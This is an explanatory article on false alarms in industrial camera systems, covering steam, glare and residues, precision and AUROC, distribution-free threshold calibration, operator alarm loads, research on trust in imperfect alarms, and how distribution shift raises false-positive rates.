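# False Positives in Industrial Computer Vision: Steam, Glare, Residues and Distribution Shift

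## What is a false positive in industrial vision, and how does a camera system raise an alarm?

Industrial computer vision uses cameras and image-analysis software to monitor equipment, products and sites. Oil and gas companies use it to detect gas leaks and fires, manufacturers to find defective parts, and airports to find debris on runways and damage to aircraft. A false positive is a report of a leak, fire, defect or object that is not there. When a false positive reaches an operator or stops a process, it becomes a false alarm. Because a video camera delivers many frames a second, one false alarm may contain many consecutive false-positive frames.

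Steam is a familiar cause of false alarms at petrochemical plants. *Real-Time Quantification of Gas Leaks Using a Snapshot Infrared Spectral Imager* (Hagen, 2025) describes a camera that identifies gases by the infrared light they absorb in ten wavelength bands. Methane appears mainly as a change in one band. A cloud of evaporating steam produces a similar change, so the camera may report a methane leak at a vent that releases only water vapour.

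Reflections can also cause false alarms in a fire detector. According to *Airborne Optical and Thermal Remote Sensing for Wildfire Detection and Monitoring*, shiny objects produce sun glints in the short-wave and mid-wave infrared, where flames also radiate strongly, so a piece of bright metal can pass for a hot spot. On a production line, a film of oil or a dried water stain can change how metal reflects light and lead the inspection system to report a scratch or a dent. *Sequential PatchCore* (Mao, Fulir and colleagues, 2025) shows a water stain on sheet metal that looks much like a dent, and lists fingerprints and stickers among the residues that share visual features with defects.

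Whether such a report is false depends on what the camera's owner wants to find. *Explore Spatio-temporal Aggregation for Insubstantial Object Detection* (2022) proposes using cameras to look for steam from leaking boiler tubes and pipelines, where steam is what the system should report. *ToF Intensity-Guided Cross-Modal Region of Interest Generation for Metal Surface Defect Detection* lists oil contamination as a surface defect, along with scratches and dents. According to Mao and colleagues, the customer who commissions the system defines what a defect is.

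The count of false positives also depends on who labelled the test images. *A Real-Time On-Device Defect Detection Framework for Laser Power-Meter Sensors* (2025) reports that most of the apparent false positives were faint but real defects that human inspectors had missed. The developers judged their own system's errors, and independent inspectors might have classified some of them differently.

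### From scene to alarm

*A Multi-Stage Computer Vision Framework for Real-Time Fire Detection* (Taş, 2026) gives the settings for nearly every stage of a fire-detection system that runs on ordinary surveillance cameras, so it is a convenient example. Suppose one of the cameras watches a pump hall at night, and a lamp shines on the wet floor. The reflection is a likely source of false positives, since Taş lists reflective surfaces, indicator lights and furnace glows as persistent ones.

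Lighting determines which features of a scene the camera can capture. *ISP-AD* (2025), a dataset of images from industrial screen printing, uses three lighting arrangements for one product. Most scratches in the transparent top layer appear only under brightfield illumination, where the camera collects light that the surface reflects directly. Printing defects appear under darkfield illumination, where the camera collects scattered light, and pinholes appear when light shines through the foil. The lens determines how much of the scene each pixel covers. In *ISP-AD*, the field of view can reach a square metre, and many defects span only a few pixels.

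The sensor converts the light into numbers and adds its own errors. Gas cameras often record a narrow infrared band. The camera in *Infrared Gas Detection Method Based on Non-Solid Characteristics and Spatiotemporal Information* covers 3.2 to 3.4 micrometres, around methane's absorption peak, at 320 × 256 pixels and 30 frames a second. Hagen's camera uses an array of cheaper uncooled detectors. Without correction, such an array stays calibrated for only a couple of seconds, after which drift alone makes the scene's spectrum appear to change.

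Preprocessing prepares the frame for the model. At night, many surveillance cameras switch to near-infrared and produce almost grey images. Taş's software recognises these frames by the small difference between their colour channels and raises their local contrast. In Taş's tuning runs, the strongest enhancement settings amplified sensor noise and let more false positives past the later motion check.

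A neural network now draws boxes around possible flames and smoke and gives each box a score. A box counts as a detection if its score is above the alarm threshold, which is 0.40 for fire. The software lowers this threshold by 0.12 for near-infrared frames, in which fire stands out less, and by another 0.08 in the upper part of the frame, to catch faint early smoke. A reflection on the pump hall floor at night therefore needs a score of only 0.28, so one that scored 0.30 would count as fire at night but not by day. In *MmodalFire*, a dataset of indoor fire tests, dry ice and a person walking through the room brought the video model's fire probability to 0.58, above the threshold of 0.5, while the other sensors in the room gave 0.03.

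Taş's software checks the box further before raising an alarm. It discards the box if too few of its pixels differ from a running model of the background, or if its centre lies in a zone the user has marked as normally hot. Detections must then continue for 2.0 seconds (1.2 at night), with no gap longer than half a second, before the software treats them as one event. A steady reflection would probably be discarded because it differs too little from the background model, but one that ripples on the wet floor could pass every check.

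Grouping frames in this way removes brief disturbances. *Computationally Efficient Wildfire Detection Method Using a Deep Convolutional Network* reports that, in day-long videos without fire, dust triggered single frames and then cleared for the next few. On Taş's non-fire video, the bare detector raised eight false alarms and the full pipeline raised none. Eight alarms is a small sample, and on external video the pipeline caught only 44–61% of fire events, depending on the threshold.

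Finally, the software logs the event and sends a signal to an operator or to other equipment. Some fire alarm systems add a human check at this point. *Identifying Characteristic Fire Properties with Stationary and Non-Stationary Fire Alarm Systems* describes two-stage alarms, in which a supervisor must acknowledge the first stage.

### Counting the outcomes

Take 15 metal parts, five of them scratched, and suppose that a model gives them these scores:

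- Scratched parts: 0.95, 0.88, 0.74, 0.61, 0.35
- Good parts: 0.79, 0.66, 0.52, 0.44, 0.40, 0.31, 0.27, 0.20, 0.14, 0.08

With the alarm threshold at 0.60, the 15 parts fall into four groups.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Scratched** | 4 true positives | 1 false negative |
| **Good** | 2 false positives | 8 true negatives |

The false-positive rate is the share of normal images that the system flags (here 2 of 10, or 20%). Precision is the share of alarms that are correct (4 of 6, or 67%). Recall is the share of real defects that the system flags (4 of 5, or 80%). Raising the threshold to 0.80 removes both false positives and lifts precision to 100%, but the system finds only 2 of the 5 scratches, so recall drops to 40%. Precision also depends on the base rate, which is the share of examined cases in which the real event occurs. The rarer the event, the larger the share of alarms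 that come from normal images.

Research papers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) instead of these figures. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal image scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. The five scratched and ten good parts form 50 pairs. The top two scratched parts score higher than all ten good parts, the part at 0.74 scores higher than nine, the part at 0.61 higher than eight, and the part at 0.35 higher than five. The scratched part therefore scores higher in 42 of the 50 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84, whether the threshold is 0.60 or 0.80.

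A detector with a high AUROC can therefore still flag normal images and miss defects. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (Deng, 2026) tested several detectors on *ISP-AD* images at a fixed threshold. One had an AUROC of 0.974, yet it flagged 6.8% of normal images and caught only 70.7% of small point defects. Across three random splits of the data, its AUROC varied by about 0.006, while its recall on those defects ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%. Part of the gap between AUROC and recall may arise because the AUROC covered every type of anomaly and the recall only the small defects. The variation in recall is harder to explain this way, though it was measured on only 33 defect images.

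Terms vary between industries. *Enhancing Open-Space Gas Detection Limit* uses "false detection" for a gas camera that reports a leak when there is none. Manufacturers use "false call" when a system rejects a good part or sends it for review. *A Novel Strategy for Improving Robustness in Computer Vision Manufacturing Defect Detection* (2023) reverses the convention by treating the good part as the "positive", so its false positive is a defective part that the system passes as good. A low false-positive rate in such a paper means that the system passes few defective parts, and does not measure needless alarms.

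### Two kinds of model

The scores can come from a supervised model or from an anomaly detector, and the two produce false positives for different reasons.

A supervised model learns from labelled examples. A classifier assigns a whole image to a class, and an object detector such as Taş's also locates the event in the image. Wang (2019), in *Machine Vision for Natural Gas Methane Emissions Detection Using an Infrared Camera*, trained a neural network to classify infrared images as showing a methane leak or no leak, with up to 99% accuracy. Such a model learns whatever separates the two sets of examples. If the leak-free set contains no steam, training does not require the model to distinguish steam from gas.

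An anomaly detector learns only from normal images and flags whatever departs from them. In *A Survey on Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Industrial Images*, Cui, Liu and Lian (2022) argue that this is practical because factories have many images of good parts and few of defects, and because a model of normal appearance can also catch new kinds of defects. For the same reason, it can flag a harmless stain that does not appear in the training images.

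*Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) introduced PatchCore, which shows the mechanism clearly. PatchCore uses a neural network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The network converts each small patch of an image into a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarises how the patch and its immediate surroundings look. PatchCore stores the vectors from normal images in a memory bank. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) gives typical sizes of 784 patches per image and about 200,000 vectors from 200 to 300 training images. To save time, PatchCore then thins the bank, choosing which vectors to keep so that every discarded one has a close neighbour among them. Roth and colleagues kept as little as 1% of the bank with almost no loss of accuracy.

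For a new image, PatchCore finds the distance from each patch vector *p* to the nearest stored vector *m*, and takes the largest of these distances as the raw score:

*s\** = max over all patches *p* of ( min over all stored *m* of ‖*p* − *m*‖ )

If 783 patches lie within 1 unit of a stored vector and a single patch over an oil spot lies 6 units away, the image scores 6. The method is therefore equally sensitive to small defects and small residues. A final adjustment raises the score when the nearest stored vector is far from its neighbours in the bank. As a result, a good part that resembles only a rare training example scores higher than one at the same distance from a common example.

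On MVTec AD, a public benchmark with 15 categories of industrial images, PatchCore reached an AUROC of 99.1% and misclassified 42 of 1,725 test images. Roth and colleagues counted those errors at the threshold with the best F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall. Finding that threshold requires correct labels, which a factory does not have for new parts.

Cho, Hong and Park (2026), in *Training-Label Efficiency in Vision-Based Inspection of LNG Tank Cables*, compared both kinds of model on 7,852 images of cables for liquefied natural gas tanks. They set the thresholds on separate calibration images and froze them before the test. The supervised model with the highest AUROC scored 0.9999 and flagged about 0.3% of normal images. PatchCore scored 0.8909, flagged about 23% of normal images and missed 15% of the damaged cables. When Cho and colleagues instead set PatchCore's threshold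 at the 95th percentile of scores from normal images alone, its false-positive rate fell to about 4%, but the share of defects it missed rose to roughly 58%. Cui and colleagues call this conflict between false alarms and missed defects the core unresolved problem of the field.

The comparison somewhat favors the supervised models. Nearly all the defects were cable damage, which was included in those models' training data. PatchCore also ran on a smaller network than in the original tests. Still, 16 labelled images of damaged cables in the training set were enough for a supervised model to outperform PatchCore, although choosing the threshold took about 1,070 more labelled images.

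### Distribution shift and controlled settings

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it receives in use. A new lamp, another supplier's metal or a change of season can raise the scores of normal images past a threshold that suited the old conditions.

Deng calculates how many normal images an engineer needs to claim, with 95% confidence, that the false-positive rate is at most 1%. If the threshold is the highest score among *n* independent normal images, the claim fails only when all *n* miss the top 1% of scores. The chance of that is 0.99 to the power *n*, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 299. The calculation assumes that normal images keep the same distribution of scores, and Deng states that it does not extend to a shifted distribution.

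Researchers often test detectors in a "controlled" setting, but what they control varies with the place. In a laboratory, they control nearly everything. Mao and colleagues imaged 18 flat aluminium plates from a fixed grid of viewpoints, using a camera on a robot arm inside a ring light, and masked the cut edges out of the images. Laboratory researchers can also introduce a nuisance on purpose. *Capabilities of Optical Gas Imaging* (Footer, 2020) lists steam and thermal interference among the topics of laboratory studies on infrared gas cameras.

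On a test site, researchers control the event but not its surroundings. *Evaluation of a Smart Mobile Robotic System for Industrial Plant Inspection* (2024) describes a test in a German chemical park, where the team installed an artificial methane leak in front of a pipeline, set the flow to about 40 millilitres a minute and filmed it from 2 metres away. Detection was stable in wind of up to about 2 metres a second. This kind of test measures recall, but measuring a false-positive rate requires long periods without any leak, with the steam, traffic and weather of a working plant in view.

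On a production line, the manufacturer fixes the camera and lamps, but the product keeps varying. In screen printing, the process studied in *ISP-AD*, almost every step can go wrong, and defects and dirt appear unpredictably. The position of the parts may also need to be controlled, since small metal components that move quickly through the inspection area must be separated and aligned before a detector can examine them one by one.

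## How many false alarms will a deployed system raise, and how do operators respond?

The number of false alarms depends on the false-positive rate and on how many harmless cases the system examines. Suppose a factory inspects 10,000 parts a day, of which 0.1% are defective, and its inspection system has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Ten parts are defective, and the system flags 9.5 of them on an average day. It also flags 1% of the 9,990 good parts, which adds about 100 false calls. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*,

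precision = *r b* / ( *r b* + *f* (1 − *b*) )

which comes to 8.7% here. Inspectors who pull a flagged part off the line will find nothing wrong with it more than nine times out of ten.

The same system would have a precision of 99% on a test set with equal numbers of good and defective parts. In the factory, even perfect recall would raise precision only to 9.1%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49% and leave ten false calls a day. In the tests on cables for liquefied natural gas tanks, the best supervised model flagged about 0.3% of normal images, which would mean about 30 false calls a day on this line. PatchCore flagged about 4% at its stricter threshold, or about 400 a day.

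### Frames and events

A system that checks a camera's view every 10 seconds makes 8,640 decisions a day, whether or not anything happens. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it raises about nine false alarms a day for that camera. If a real leak appears in view once a month and the system catches it, about one alarm in 260 is correct.

These nine false positives will arrive unevenly because neighbouring frames are not independent. A steam cloud in one frame is usually still there in the next, and a detector that mistakes it for gas once will probably do so again. At 30 frames a second, a camera records about 2.6 million frames a day, and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would affect about 2,600 of them. Those frames make up four or five events if each disturbance lasts 20 seconds, but about 260 if each lasts a third of a second. A site therefore cannot work out how many times the alarm will sound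 from a per-frame rate alone.

Dependence between frames also makes time filters less effective. If frames were independent, requiring three positives in a row would reduce a false positive rate of 0.1% per frame to one in a billion. But a plume that drifts past for a minute still satisfies that rule, and it would also outlast the two seconds that Taş's fire detector requires. The useful figure is the number of false alarms per camera per day, with a stated rule for when one event ends and the next begins.

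Short trials give only weak evidence about the false alarm rate. Even if false alarms came independently and at a constant rate, a month without any would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with one every ten days. Steam and glare also vary with the season, so a summer month without false alarms is even weaker evidence about January.

### Setting a threshold for a stated false-positive rate

To predict the number of alarms, an engineer needs the false-positive rate at the threshold in use, which the AUROC does not provide. The AUROC is the average recall across all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, so rates below 1%, where a production line may need to operate, make up only a hundredth of the average. A detector could miss every defect at false-positive rates below 1%, find every defect at higher rates, and still have an AUROC of 0.99.

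Deng found that two detectors can have nearly the same AUROC but very different recall. A detector built on DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, had an AUROC of 0.974 on *ISP-AD* images but caught only 70.7% of small point defects. On images from the same optical set-up, one run of EfficientAD had an AUROC of 0.978 and a recall of 97.0%. The comparison favours EfficientAD, because Deng had used these images to choose how long to train it and it flagged 8.5% of normal images, against 6.8% for the DINOv2 detector. Even so, the difference of 0.004 in AUROC did not indicate the gap of 26 percentage points in recall.

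In both cases the AUROC covered more types of defect than the recall did. In Deng's tests on Magnetic Tile Defect, a public set of images of magnetic tiles, both measures covered the same 392 defects. The detector with the higher AUROC (0.771 against 0.743) had slightly lower recall (36.5% against 37.2%).

Deng's alternative is to derive the threshold from the scores of normal images:

1. The engineer sets aside normal images that played no part in building the model, scores them and sorts the scores. Deng used 150.
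2. The engineer chooses the highest acceptable false-positive rate and a level of confidence, which in Deng's main tests were 10% and 95%.
3. Each of the 150 images has a 10% chance of scoring in the top tenth of all normal images. About 15 should do so, and the binomial distribution gives a 96.9% chance that at least nine will. For ten, the chance is below 95%.
4. The engineer therefore places the threshold at the ninth-highest score. Whenever at least nine images land in the top tenth, the ninth-highest score lies there too, and no more than 10% of future normal images can exceed it.

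The method is called distribution-free because it works for any shape of score distribution. A simpler rule would set the threshold so that exactly 10% of the calibration images score above it, but the true rate would then exceed 10% about half the time. The safety margin lowers the false-positive rate to about 6% on average, but also lowers recall somewhat. In Deng's *ISP-AD* tests, the detectors flagged between 4.8% and 6.8% of normal images.

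For a target false-positive rate of 1%, the engineer needs at least 299 calibration images before even the highest score is a safe enough threshold. With 150 images, there is a 22% chance that none of them falls in the top 1% of normal scores, so the engineer can be at most 78% confident of meeting the target. The table lists Deng's minimum number of images for other targets and the number of false calls each rate would produce among the factory's 9,990 good parts.

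| Target false-positive rate | Normal images needed | False calls a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 999 |
| 5% | 59 | 500 |
| 2% | 149 | 200 |
| 1% | 299 | 100 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10 |

The required number of images is roughly three divided by the target false-alarm rate. With more images than this, an engineer can support the same claim at a lower threshold, which improves recall. Deng considers the 10% setting suitable for benchmarks or for a screening stage with human review, but does not recommend it for production in general.

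The 95% applies to the calibration procedure, so any single calibration can still miss its target. On the magnetic tiles, one detector flagged 4.8% and 5.2% of normal images in two data splits but 12.3% in the third, above the 10% limit.

The guarantee also requires the calibration images to be independent. If an engineer cuts 299 images from 30 sheets of metal, and images of the same sheet look alike, they may provide little more evidence than 30 independent images, which support a claim of 10% rather than 1%. Deng advises calibrating by batch or by specimen in such cases. The problem is worse for a fixed camera, because 299 consecutive frames of a quiet pump hall provide little more evidence than one image.

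The guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift. If a lamp ages and good parts begin to score higher, the calculation does not limit the share that exceeds the old threshold, which could be 2% or 60%. Deng suggests that engineers consider recalibrating after a change of camera, lighting, tooling, material or process.

A detector can also fail before anyone sets a threshold. One of Deng's EfficientAD runs finished training but produced no usable scores, because two scaling values were identical, which caused a division by zero. Deng left this run out of the average but still listed it among those attempted.

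### Alarms that point to the wrong place

An alarm on a defective part counts as correct even if the detector reacted to something other than the defect. Deng examined this with 120 *ISP-AD* images of point defects from three optical set-ups, testing each of three detectors on all three set-ups. The highest-scoring part of the image overlapped the area marked as defective in 230 of 378 alarms, or 61%.

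Some of that overlap could be chance. If the defects in a dataset tend to lie in the same part of the image, alarms from a detector that always scores that part highest will overlap most of them. Deng therefore repeated the comparison using each image's scores and the defect outlines from other images. For DINOv2 on one set-up, an alarm overlapped the correct outline in 68.7% of defect images and the outlines from other images in 68.0%. In eight of the nine combinations, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero at 95% confidence. The exception was DINOv2 on a different set-up, with 38.2% for the correct outlines and 12.3% for the others.

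On that set-up, PatchCore raised 43 alarms on defective images, but only three overlapped the defect. It flagged 35% of the defective images and 6.8% of the normal ones, so the defective images evidently differed from the normal ones, but usually somewhere other than the defect. An inspector who checks the area flagged by such an alarm will find sound material and may dismiss a correct alarm as false.

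The test has little power when defects look alike and appear in the same position, because outlines from other images then fit almost as well as the correct one. The near-chance results may therefore reflect the layout of the *ISP-AD* images as much as the behaviour of the detectors. On the magnetic tiles, both detectors overlapped the correct outline far more than chance would predict, with 26.0% for one (5.8% by chance) and 30.1% for the other (6.9% by chance).

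### How many alarms an operator can handle

Control room operators receive camera alarms in addition to those from pumps, valves and tanks. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, process plants' alarm reports typically base their targets on EEMUA 191, guidance from an association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. The reports often copy targets directly from these documents, although many sites set their own action limits.

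A table from Emerson, a supplier of plant control systems, gives a target of fewer than 288 alarms per operator per day, or 12 an hour, and lists more than 432 a day as requiring action. ABB, another supplier, cites a stricter EEMUA recommendation of less than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation, or 144 a day. ABB says EEMUA 191 is not mandatory but that a number of regulators recognise it as good practice. Airports apply separate false-alarm limits to systems that detect runway debris.

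At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a camera that makes 8,640 decisions a day averages 8.64 false positives a day. Seventeen such cameras would exceed 144 alarms a day, and 33 would raise about 285, nearly the whole allowance of 288, before any other equipment raised an alarm. Grouping frames into events would lower the total but not prevent alarms from bunching. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) describes an alarm flood as more alarms than an operator can manage effectively, for example more than ten in ten minutes, and considers it over when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The target in Emerson's table is less than 1% of the time in flood. A bank of steam that crosses the views of 11 cameras could start a flood on a day with few other alarms.

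Alarm-load limits count all alarms, whether or not they are correct. The camera with nine false positives a day and one real leak a month is well within every limit above, although 259 of its 260 alarms are false. IChemE defines an alarm as indicating a problem that requires the operator to act, and those 259 indicate no such problem. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* states that meeting the EEMUA recommendations may require a plant to cut its alarms by an order of magnitude, and that the number of alarms is not the only factor to consider.

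### Experiments with unreliable alarms

Psychologists who study automation distinguish compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which means leaving the equipment alone while the alarm is silent. In theory, false alarms weaken only compliance, and missed events weaken only reliance.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; published as a journal article in 2007) tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge and pressing a key when its value left a permitted range. They did 20 practice trials and then 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of which contained such a failure. One group had no aid, a second had an aid that was always right, and the other two had aids that were right 60% of the time. One of these imperfect aids sounded for all 40 failures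 but also on 32 of the 40 normal trials. The other gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told participants which kind of error to expect.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time to report a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Mean time to respond to a correct alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
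| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

The sensitivity *d′* measures how well participants told failures from normal readings, with 0 meaning guesswork. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid were slower and less accurate than students with no aid. They agreed with 93% of the correct alarms, but their long response times suggest that they checked the gauge first. They also held the joystick target less steadily than the group with the perfect aid, even while the alarm was silent, so the false alarms harmed both reliance and compliance. The miss-prone aid did not harm compliance. Tracking was somewhat worse with false alarms than with misses, but the difference was not statistically significant.

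The false-alarm-prone aid had a precision of 56%, about six times that of the factory system at the start of this section. But it sounded 72 times in 40 minutes, or 18 times every ten minutes, which is a continuous alarm flood and much more than a plant would tolerate. The miss-prone aid sounded twice every ten minutes. The interruptions themselves may therefore have caused part of the damage, an explanation Dixon and colleagues also consider. They add that people notice a false alarm at once but may not notice a miss.

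Eye tracking partly supports the distinction between compliance and reliance. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) compared aids that were right 60% of the time during simulated drone missions. Participants were slower to look at the system gauges after an alert when the aid was prone to false alarms, and they looked away from the ground they were supposed to be searching when it was prone to misses.

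Other experiments disagree about whether false alarms or misses do more harm. *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a doctoral dissertation (Schuler, 2024), reviews several of them. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) gave student pilots an aid that warned of conflicts with other aircraft. The pilots performed better with four false alarms for every miss than with equal numbers of each. Gérard and Manzey (2010) simulated the control room of a chemical plant. When precision fell from 90% to 70%, participants followed about a quarter fewer alarms without checking. Reliance dropped by a similar amount when the share of silences that were correct fell only from 98% to 93%, so these participants reacted more strongly to misses.

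Task difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) points out that most studies used difficult detection tasks, and cites an experiment with easily recognised errors in which false alarms and misses had similar effects on trust. The consequences of errors matter too, since a false alarm on a train may cause only a delay. Errors from industrial cameras could be easy or hard to recognise. Steam from a known vent is easy to recognise on video, but a faint stain on brushed metal may not be.

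### When is an unreliable alarm better than none?

Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. They scored each comparison by whether the aid significantly helped or harmed, then fitted a line relating these scores to the share of the aid's judgements that were correct. The line crossed from harm to benefit at 70% correct, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

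Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using 34 comparisons from 12 studies and measuring effect size instead of statistical significance. They estimated a crossover of 65%, close to the original, but the interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies showed any harm, and without them there would have been no crossover. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks.

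Neither figure applies well to rare events. The factory system is correct on 99% of parts because nearly all parts are good and it passes nearly all of them, but more than 90% of its alarms are false. A system that never raised an alarm would be correct on 99.9% of parts. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. Its score was above the 65% criterion when they counted every case where it correctly raised no alarm, and below it when they counted none of those cases.

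Rein and colleagues found no reliable relationship between an aid's precision and its benefit. In one visual search experiment, an aid with a precision of only 23% improved performance. Participants in that experiment, and in several others with clear benefits, had a single task. All nine harmful effects came from experiments in which people did several tasks at once and the measured task was not the main one. Control-room operators usually work under conditions closer to those multitasking experiments.

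### Ignoring alarms and checking them

Whether people can check alarms may matter more than how often the alarms are false. Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014), again in a simulated chemical plant, with alarm precision between 10% and 90%. When participants could not check alarms, they left many unanswered if precision was low, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect. Some ignored at least 90% of alarms, but only where precision was 50% or lower. When participants could check, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took more effort. When the researchers made the other task more demanding, participants began to ignore alarms again.

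Schuler also combined results from 22 studies in which people worked on two tasks at once. For every ten-point rise in precision, the share of alarms that people followed without checking rose by about seven points, and the share they checked fell by about five. Below a precision of roughly 70%, people checked alarms more often than they followed them without checking. Only three of the studies measured checking after alarms, so the 70% figure is approximate.

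These results are fairly encouraging for camera systems, since an operator can often check an alarm by looking at the picture. However, at 30 seconds per check, the 100 false calls on the example production line take 50 minutes a day, and 285 false alarms from 33 cameras take almost two and a half hours. A control room operator may also face the most camera alarms when the rest of the plant is busiest, which is when Manzey's participants stopped answering.

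Trust is also slow to recover. Hutchinson and colleagues (2022), also reviewed by Schuler, had participants classify vessels with an aid whose accuracy changed between 55% and 95%. Participants cut their use of the aid substantially when its accuracy fell, but increased it only slowly when accuracy rose. Operators may therefore continue to doubt a noisy detector for some time after it is repaired.

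### Raised thresholds and muted cameras

Staff who receive too many false alarms can raise the alarm threshold. Deng's guarantee still holds, because even fewer normal images can exceed the new threshold, but it does not cover recall. In the tests on tank cables, the stricter threshold that removed most of PatchCore's false positives also made it miss more than half of the defects. Staff notice the drop in alarms the same day but learn about the missed defects only when a part fails or someone finds the damage by other means.

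The miss-prone aid in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues behaved much like a detector with its threshold set too high. Participants trusted its few alarms and responded to them almost immediately. They also caught 95% of the failures it missed, but they knew it would miss some, had only one gauge to watch and saw a failure in half the trials. Their extra vigilance also led to false reports. When the aid was rightly silent, participants reported a failure 18% of the time, against 7% with the perfect aid. An operator with 33 camera feeds and one leak a month has little chance of making up for a detector's misses in the same way, especially without being told that the threshold has changed.

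Muting a camera removes all its false alarms and reduces its recall to zero. Staff probably most want to mute the cameras that face steam vents or hot equipment, and some of these may also cover places where leaks or fires start. Plants do track disabled alarms, and a second table from Emerson gives a target of less than 1% of alarms out of service on average and an action limit of 5%. If a group of 33 cameras were assessed separately, muting one would exceed the target and muting two would exceed the action limit. In a plant with 5,000 alarms in total, however, staff could mute all 33 and still report only 0.7% out of service.

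## How does distribution shift turn normal images into alarms?

Worn tools, ageing sensors, new lamps and new materials can all cause distribution shift, according to Weatherly and Lin (2026) in *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge*. They note that this shift can make a detector flag normal products or miss real defects. Which error occurs depends on what has changed and how the detector computes its scores.

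### Changes in images, frequencies and definitions

Let *x* be an image and *y* its correct label, either "normal" or "event". Distribution shift means that the joint probability P(*x*, *y*) differs between development and use. This probability can be written as P(*x*) P(*y* | *x*) or as P(*y*) P(*x* | *y*). A change in any of these factors is a shift, but its effect on false positives depends on which factor changes.

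Under covariate shift, P(*x*) changes while P(*y* | *x*) stays the same. For example, when a factory replaces a lamp, the images of its metal parts become brighter, but a sound part is still sound. Moving the camera and repainting the wall behind the conveyor are also covariate shifts. The model then gives good parts different scores, so the false-positive rate can change.

Under label shift, the base rate P(*y*) changes while P(*x* | *y*) stays the same, so events and normal cases look as they did before. Suppose the factory that inspects 10,000 parts a day halves its defect rate from 0.1% to 0.05%. Recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, so the system still makes about 100 false calls a day. But its precision falls from 8.7% to 4.5%.

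The mix of normal cases can change too, and this does affect the false-positive rate. Suppose a gas detector flags 0.1% of leak-free frames without steam and 20% of those with steam. If steam appears in 1% of leak-free frames, the overall false-positive rate is 0.3%. If cold weather raises that share to 10%, the overall rate rises to 2.1%, even though the rates for frames with and without steam are unchanged. Strictly, this is no longer label shift, because P(*x* | normal) has changed.

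Under concept shift, P(*y* | *x*) changes, so the correct label for the same image changes. Suppose a customer rejects scratches longer than 0.2 mm, and the system correctly flags 40 scratched parts a day. If the customer then relaxes the limit to 0.5 mm and 30 of the 40 scratches are shorter than that, those 30 alarms become false positives, even though the images and scores are the same.

Real shifts often combine several of these changes. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied eight tasks with naturally occurring shifts, and in four of them class frequencies changed along with the images. A gas camera moved from a dry well site to a refinery would likewise encounter a new background, more steam and probably a different leak rate.

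### How a rise in scores multiplies false positives

Suppose the scores of normal images follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then allows 1% false positives. If new lighting raises every score by *δ* standard deviations, the rate becomes

false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(2.33 − *δ*)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of the bell curve below *z*. A rise of one standard deviation gives a rate of about 9%, and a rise of two gives about 37%. The model has not changed, and neither has the threshold. The table applies the calculation to the factory's 9,990 good parts and adds a stricter threshold of 3.09, which allows 0.1% under the old lighting.

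| Rise in scores (standard deviations) | Rate at threshold 2.33 | False calls a day | Rate at threshold 3.09 | False calls a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 340 | 0.5% | 50 |
| 1 | 9.2% | 920 | 1.8% | 180 |
| 2 | 37% | 3,700 | 14% | 1,400 |

The stricter threshold produces fewer false calls in every row, but the same change in lighting multiplies them by a larger factor. A slow drift eventually has the same effect and is harder to notice. If scores rise by a tenth of a standard deviation each month, the false-call rate at the lower threshold goes from 1% to only 1.3% in the first month, but reaches 9% after ten months.

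False alarms can increase even if the average score doesn't rise. If changing daylight leaves the mean at 0 but increases the standard deviation by 50%, about 6% of normal images exceed the threshold of 2.33.

These percentages assume that scores follow a bell curve, which real scores may not. With an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail, a rise of one standard deviation would turn 1% into 2.7%, and a rise of two would turn it into 7.4%. An engineer therefore has to measure the effect on real scores.

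A test of ranking alone may not reveal the problem. Suppose defective parts score three standard deviations higher than good ones on average, with the same spread, giving an AUROC of 0.98. If the new lamp raises all scores equally, a test run only under that lamp also gives 0.98, because the images keep the same order. The AUROC falls only when the test mixes images from both lamps.

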